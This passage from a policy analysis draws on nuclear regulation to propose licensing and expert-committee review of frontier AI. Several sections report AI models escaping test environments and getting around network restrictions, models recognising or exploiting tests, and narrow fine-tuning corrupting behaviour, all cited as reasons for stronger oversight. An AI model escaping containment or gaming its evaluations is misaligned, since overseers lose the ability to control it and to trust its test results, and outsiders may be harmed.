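| Customer's fine-tune | A license for each customer's version | One evaluation of the whole fine-tuning service | The company answers for what it lets customers do |
| Publishing the weights | A new license | An application, because the main barrier goes | Notice, or approval if the law demands it |
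| Distilled copy | Nothing, unless the copy crosses the threshold itself | Nothing, because the copier has no license | Nothing for the copier, but the original developer may have to guard against copying |

Even for an update, which looks like the easiest case for a 50.59-style rule, the company first has to find out whether the risk has grown. Suppose the new version completes 77 percent of the tasks, three points more than the old one. Two tests of 200 tasks each can differ by eight points through chance alone, so the company can't tell whether the model has improved. To detect a three-point rise reliably, it would need about 3,200 tasks for each version, or somewhat fewer if both versions attempted the same ones.

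Small increases also add up. If monthly updates each raised the score by two points and the company compared each version only with the one before, the model would go from 74 to 98 percent in a year without any single change looking important. Section 50.59 has this weakness, because each accepted change becomes part of the safety report that the company uses for the next comparison. Industry guidance that the NRC endorses limits the effect for radiation doses by allowing each change to use up no more than a tenth of the remaining distance to the legal limit. An AI regulator could require the company to compare every update with the originally licensed version.

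Customer fine-tuning is harder to license. Under ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, modified versions of an approved model would also need the license for applications, but approval would be automatic if the model's abilities had not grown significantly. This would spare thousands of harmless projects a full review. It would also have approved the model that Betley and colleagues produced, because the training changed the model's behavior without making it noticeably more capable. Any automatic approval should therefore depend on tests of behavior as well as ability. The developer could run these tests, since customers usually fine-tune the model on the developer's computers.

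If the company wants to publish the weights, it would need the regulator's approval under a 50.59-style rule. The regulator would need tests of a version that experts had deliberately fine-tuned to do harm, because those tests give the most realistic picture of what the public would be getting. The regulator would also have to treat its approval as permanent.

The foreign firm needs no one's permission. Suppose it collects a million answers of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each. At $10 per million tokens, the answers would cost $10,000, while the original training run cost $430 million. The firm would still have to pay for its own training, but that could use far less compute than any threshold.

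### Licensing the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer because its identity changes more slowly than its models do. Their sample wording covers any organization that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They think about five to ten American firms are at the frontier. Because these firms would report at set intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in the models they were training, storing or using, the law would not have to define a "new model." The firms would also report important decisions between those regular reports.

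The approach also covers training secrets, dishonest employees and internal use, which a rule about released models misses. It covers combinations of models too. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a highly capable agent that knows nothing secret about biological weapons, alongside a weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might pass its own tests, but together they could be dangerous. A law that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would also give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

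The $1 billion threshold needs refining, because the developer in the example could spend $430 million on its training run and up to $570 million on everything else without crossing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the figure only as an illustration, and they would also consider a law covering any developer that had trained one very large model. A company might split its research among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, but banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and with so few firms the split would be obvious.

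They contrast company regulation with drug approval, and describe nuclear oversight as the strictest form company regulation could take. That fits the NRC, which licenses the reactor but also judges the owner's technical qualifications, inspects its quality assurance and licenses individual operators. An AI regulator could likewise license the company and still require separate approval for a few decisions, such as publishing a model's weights.

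A regulator that can only grant or revoke a license for a whole company will hesitate to revoke one. The NRC can close one reactor and leave the owner's others running. Revoking a large AI developer's license might cut off hundreds of millions of users at once, so the law should also let the regulator suspend one model, one tool or one kind of test.

Ball and Ramakrishnan do not say how strict the rules should be, perhaps partly because they disagree about it. At a minimum, they want disclosure. The Hugging Face attack shows the limits of disclosure, since OpenAI did not act on warning signs it already had. A company license would have helped only if it had required someone to act on them, for instance by stopping a series of tests after the first escape.

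### Current safety cases, model families and security

A license could also require the developer to keep its safety case current. The case would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model's tools and filters, and the developer would have to revise the case before changing any of them. This would handle updates and new tools better than a one-time approval.

Earlier inspections at the San Onofre nuclear plant had found many changes to the steam generators over 25 years that were never recorded in the plant's safety report. The company submitted six updates to the report in ten years, and NRC staff documented only two reviews of them, according to World Nuclear News. An AI regulator would receive updates far more often, so it would have to automate much of the checking or accept reading only a sample.

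Approval by model family would cut the number of reviews. The regulator would set limits on measured abilities and tools, and the developer could release any version within them. The NRC does something similar with early site permits, where a company can give upper limits for features such as heat output. Approval should depend on test results rather than product names, because models in the same product line, such as o1, o1-mini and o3-mini, improved quickly. Family approval would work best for small updates and would do little about abilities the tests didn't cover.

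Security conditions are the easiest to write, because an inspector can check them without knowing exactly what a model can do. Smith suggests controls on who can reach the model, programs to detect disloyal employees, and protections for the weights in the hardware itself. A regulator could also limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At ten megabits per second, a thief would need more than nine days to copy a terabyte, which a fast office connection could send in two hours. The delay would give guards time to notice. The same conditions would help contain tests, although OpenAI's models got around its restriction on network access.

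Rules for data centers could catch some copying that model licenses miss. ControlAI would license any data center above 10^17 operations per second and require it to know its customers. About 100 of the chips in the hypothetical training run would reach that speed. Distilling a model with 10^24 operations would occupy a data center of that size for nearly four months, so the operator could notice the work even though the model would be far below ControlAI's training threshold of 10^25 operations. But the regulator would have to supervise many small data centers, most of which have nothing to do with dangerous models.

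### Failures that none of these repairs

Once weights are published or stolen, a license can't control all the copies. The regulator can fine the company that lost them, and a well-designed security rule makes the loss less likely, but neither removes copies that others already have. An American license also doesn't cover a copy that a foreign firm distills, unless the firm sells it in the United States or rents American computers.

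Every remedy weakens as training gets cheaper. Company licenses work while only a few firms can afford to build dangerous models. If hundreds could, Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they do not have "any very good answer." They warn that government restrictions on who can possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and probably wouldn't work without close cooperation between countries. They favor heavy spending to protect essential systems such as power grids and hospitals, partly with the help of frontier models.

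Undetected flaws are the other gap. A company that has not noticed a dangerous ability can't report it, include it in a safety case or recognize that an update has made it worse. San Onofre's owner failed to notice a flaw in its steam generators, even though steam generators are much better understood than AI models.

Regulators should be careful about restricting open weights to prevent attacks, because defenders use them too. When OpenAI's staff contacted Hugging Face about the July attack, Hugging Face had already stopped it and was using its own open-source models to reconstruct what the intruders had done.

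## Could an expert committee review frontier AI as the Committee reviewed reactors?

Outsiders can catch dangers that a company has overlooked, as the Committee did with NuScale's reactor. A similar committee for AI would need a basis in law, members from outside the regulator, a duty to review every case, public letters, and knowledge carried over from one model's review to the next. It would have no veto. Several bodies already examine AI models, but none has all of these features.

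### Who examines frontier models now

The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A new director lasted only days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The center has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular models, and in August Congress began asking why.

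Two former officials said the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an account of a plan to move three senior officials there. Some think this could bring the center more influence and money, but critics fear it could lead the center to soften findings that embarrass the industry.

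The National Security Agency (NSA) has a separate role under Executive Order 14409, which sets up a classified test of models' hacking ability. Developers who take part let the government examine the strongest models for up to 30 days before the first outside partners get them. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reports that the White House finished the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the White House had not released the text. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

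Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, publishes far more. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that its pre-release tests have uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. But the institute can't compel a company to share a model. In September the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days.

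The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned the Prime Minister on November 29 in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham's office published the letter the next day, whereas the AEC withheld its advisers' 1956 letter on the Fermi reactor from the public.

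The closest match to the Committee is the European Union's scientific panel, whose independent experts took up their posts under the AI Act in June 2026. They advise the AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and can alert it to systemic risks. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the panel contributed to the questions the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had breached containment. The AI Office has been able to demand access to models since August 2, but *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit has only 36 people. In late November the panel was still defining its first projects.

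California's vetoed SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models, which *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (Bennett, 2025) describes as a new state agency to oversee the development of these models. Under the bill's final text, the board would have had nine members, one of them from the AI industry. SB 53, which California passed the next year, has no such board.

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, has no official powers and can examine only what a company agrees to show it.

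| | Powers | People | Access to models | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Tests models but can't block a release | Commerce Department staff under an acting director | Companies volunteer it | No recent reports on individual models |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests and advises | Government staff | Companies volunteer it | Frequent research, and the November letter |
| EU scientific panel | Advises the AI Office and can alert it to risks | Independent experts | The AI Office can demand it | Notices of its meetings |
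| Board of Frontier Models | Would have overseen developers | Nine appointees | The bill relied on outside audits | Never began |
| METR | None | The nonprofit's own researchers | By agreement with each company | Its own reports |

### What a law would add

Without a vote in Congress, the administration could rename CAISI, replace its leaders and let its reports lapse. The AEC could have dissolved its first safety panels just as easily before 1957. The draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of would have given the center a basis in law and $100 million a year, according to Bullock. It would also have moved the center out of its parent institute and let it license private auditors.

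A law can't guarantee that an AI committee will have good members or a generous budget, but it should set out the members' duties, require them to publish their letters, and let them see everything the regulator sees.

Members of an AI review committee should also be able to use the model, including a version without its filters, and would need technical staff to run larger tests for them. A reactor application includes a safety report that members can study and question, because engineers can calculate much of what a plant will do, but an AI developer's report covers only what the developer thought to test.

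### Fifteen members and fifteen models

Reactor applications come slowly enough for the Committee to report on every one, but AI models come much faster. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. If each released three significant models in the second half of 2026, there would be 15 in six months. This illustrative total excludes minor updates and models that companies use only internally.

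Federal ethics law has a category for temporary advisers, who may serve up to 130 days a year. Fifteen members working to that limit would have 65 days each in half a year:

15 members × 65 days = 975 member-days

At Kemmerer, the Committee's subcommittee met for five days before the full Committee took up the application. Suppose that for each model, all 15 members of an AI committee spend five days in meetings, four days preparing and one day on the letter. Each review would take 150 member-days, and all 15 models would take 2,250. The committee could finish only six reviews. Even if the members worked full time, with about 115 working days each, they would have only 1,725 member-days.

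An AI committee could instead screen models as the Committee now screens documents, with one specialist advising the rest. Suppose three of the 15 models are novel enough for a full review. Each of the other 12 would take 10.5 member-days if a specialist spent three days reading and the whole committee spent half a day deciding.

| Approach | Member-days needed | Share of the 975 available |
|---|---|---|
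| Full review of all 15 models | 2,250 | 231% |
| Full review of 3, brief look at 12 | 576 | 59% |
| Full review of 6, brief look at 9 | 995 | 102% |

So the selective approach works if about three models in 15 are novel, but not if six are. It also works only if releases are spread out, because the committee would have about 162 member-days a month, barely enough for one full review. If two companies finished novel models in the same month, one model would have to wait or get a less thorough review.

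Smaller panels would reduce the workload. If five members did the full ten days of work on a model and the other ten spent two days each on the findings, a review would take 70 member-days. Reviewing all 15 models would take 1,050 member-days, slightly more than the committee has. But a panel of five may lack the right mix of specialists for a problem that crosses fields, as NuScale's did.

Novelty is also a worse guide to the need for a full review in AI than in reactors, because a developer can use a familiar method with much more computing power and get a model with abilities no earlier model had. The committee would therefore need to order a full review for a large jump in test scores, as well as for a new design, a new tool or a plan to publish the weights.

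### Experts with ties to the companies

Many of the people who know frontier models best work, or have worked, for the companies that build them. Khan thinks a government evaluator will have to hire from the labs because the expertise barely exists elsewhere, and wants recusal rules and cooling-off periods to limit conflicts of interest. Congress faced a similar shortage of reactor experts in 1957 and relaxed some conflict-of-interest rules to recruit them.

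Relaxing conflict-of-interest rules would be riskier for AI than for reactors. Employees of AI companies often own shares in them, and a single bad review could cut the value of those shares. Because there are so few leading companies, a member with ties to one also has an interest in how the committee treats its rivals. The law should therefore bar members from owning shares in any frontier developer or working for one, and make former employees wait a couple of years before reviewing their old company's models. The committee should also publish each recusal.

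These rules would shrink the pool of candidates and leave fewer members to share the work of each review. But not all 15 members would need to have trained frontier models. Microbiologists, network security specialists, statisticians and engineers from other hazardous industries could fill half the seats, and few of them would have a stake in an AI company.

The testers have conflicts of interest too. Bullock warns that when companies pay their own auditors, the auditors will compete to cause the least trouble. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors because they don't depend on developers' money. These centers could also do laboratory work for an AI committee.

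Private companies already help write the government's tests. In October, Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, through a partnership with CAISSI (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). Meta, which develops models the benchmark might be used to test, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. The benchmark may be sound, but someone with no stake in the results should check it.

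### Letters about secret evidence

The Committee has already had to withhold part of its reasoning from the public to protect reactor companies' trade secrets. AI companies would ask for the same protection, and an AI committee would also have better reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of how a model helped with a chemical weapon might help someone build one. If the committee published its test questions, developers might train on them, even by accident, and the scores would then mean little.

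Members could still publish their conclusion, the kinds of tests they relied on, how close the model came to the danger threshold and where they disagreed. The rest would go into a confidential annex for the regulator. Khan suggests a similar arrangement for companies' own safety reports, in which a regulator gets an unredacted copy and an official settles disputes over what the company cuts. The July 2025 text of SB 53 was a partial step toward this. According to Bennett, it required a developer that cut material from its published documents to describe the kind of material, justify the cut and keep the full version for five years.

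An AI committee could follow the same rule in its letters. Readers could not check the hidden evidence, but they would know how much of the argument depended on it. Members would also need closed sessions to discuss weapons tests. The law should limit those sessions to dangerous information and test questions, so that companies can't use them to avoid embarrassment.

### Judging danger without an agreed measure

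Critics could say that a committee cannot judge danger until scientists agree on how to measure it. Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and that even tests for chemical and biological risks lack agreed methods.

But the Committee reviewed reactors for decades before the NRC had numerical safety goals. When a score can't settle a question, experts can still ask about consequences and margins, as the Committee does. The weakness is that a committee's letter may reflect little more than what its members already believed. The committee should therefore include dissents in its letters and state what evidence would change the majority's mind.

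An AI committee could also review the tests. Khan observes that whoever defines a benchmark defines what counts as dangerous, and wants a public body to have the final say on the methods. This would be a good use of the committee's time, because one review of a widely used test would improve the evidence on every model tested with it.

### Advice that nobody has to follow

The Committee at least advises an agency that can refuse a permit, a power CAISSI lacks. Under OpenAI's proposed framework, the center would evaluate the strongest models before release, but a developer could release a model against the center's advice, or without its findings if the center missed the deadline. Khan suggests that a missed deadline should trigger a limited extension. Without one, a committee working under this framework might finish its letter after the public had started using the model.

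Bullock found a similar gap in the draft that led to the FRONTIER Act. The draft would have penalized a developer for refusing to hire an auditor, but might not have required the developer to act on the auditor's recommendations.

The committee should have to publish its letter before the regulator decides, and the regulator should have to answer each recommendation in writing. The NRC's 1981 rule gives the commissioners 90 days to answer a proposal for a new regulation, but ten days would be more realistic for an AI release. Giving the committee a veto would be worse, because part-time experts would then be making a decision that an official should have to defend, and companies would have much more to gain by influencing their appointment.

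This assumes that some official can stop a release. Until Congress gives someone that power, a committee could report on whether companies do what they have promised. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). ABC News found that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, so nobody outside them is responsible for checking whether they comply.

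### An AI list of generic safety issues

An AI committee could keep its own version of the reactor list, starting with problems that have already appeared in more than one developer's models:

| Issue | Where it has appeared | What could close it |
|---|---|---|
| Models escape from test environments | OpenAI and Anthropic | A containment standard that outside experts have tried and failed to break |
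| Models recognize tests or exploit loopholes in them | Models in general, increasingly often | Evidence that test results predict behavior in ordinary use |
| Attackers get past safeguards | Dozens of vulnerabilities that the UK institute found before release | An agreed amount of expert effort without a serious breach |
| Narrow fine-tuning spoils a model's general behavior | OpenAI's GPT-4o and a model from Alibaba | A behavior test that reliably detects the change |
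| Open models soon match closed ones | Two Chinese models | Defenses in place before a dangerous ability becomes freely available |

Reviewing one model at a time is not enough, because open models can match the hacking ability of closed ones within months. The AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download. They performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If a regulator allows a model with dangerous hacking skills only behind the developer's filters, anyone may be able to get similar skills without filters about half a year later. The committee could have good reasons to approve each closed model and still need to warn the government that power companies and hospitals had only those months to prepare.

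Some reactor problems came back after officials had declared them resolved, so a list of open AI safety issues should state what evidence would close each one and set a date for producing it. Until an issue is closed, the regulator should have to explain why each new model it affects is safe enough despite it, as an NRC appeal board required for reactors in 1977.

The committee could not rank its list by the NRC's old formula, which depended on the yearly chance of an accident, because nobody can estimate that chance for AI. Members would have to use judgment, giving priority to problems that affect many developers and cause irreversible harm. Escapes from test environments belong near the top, because an escaped model can attack outsiders before any regulator has reviewed it.
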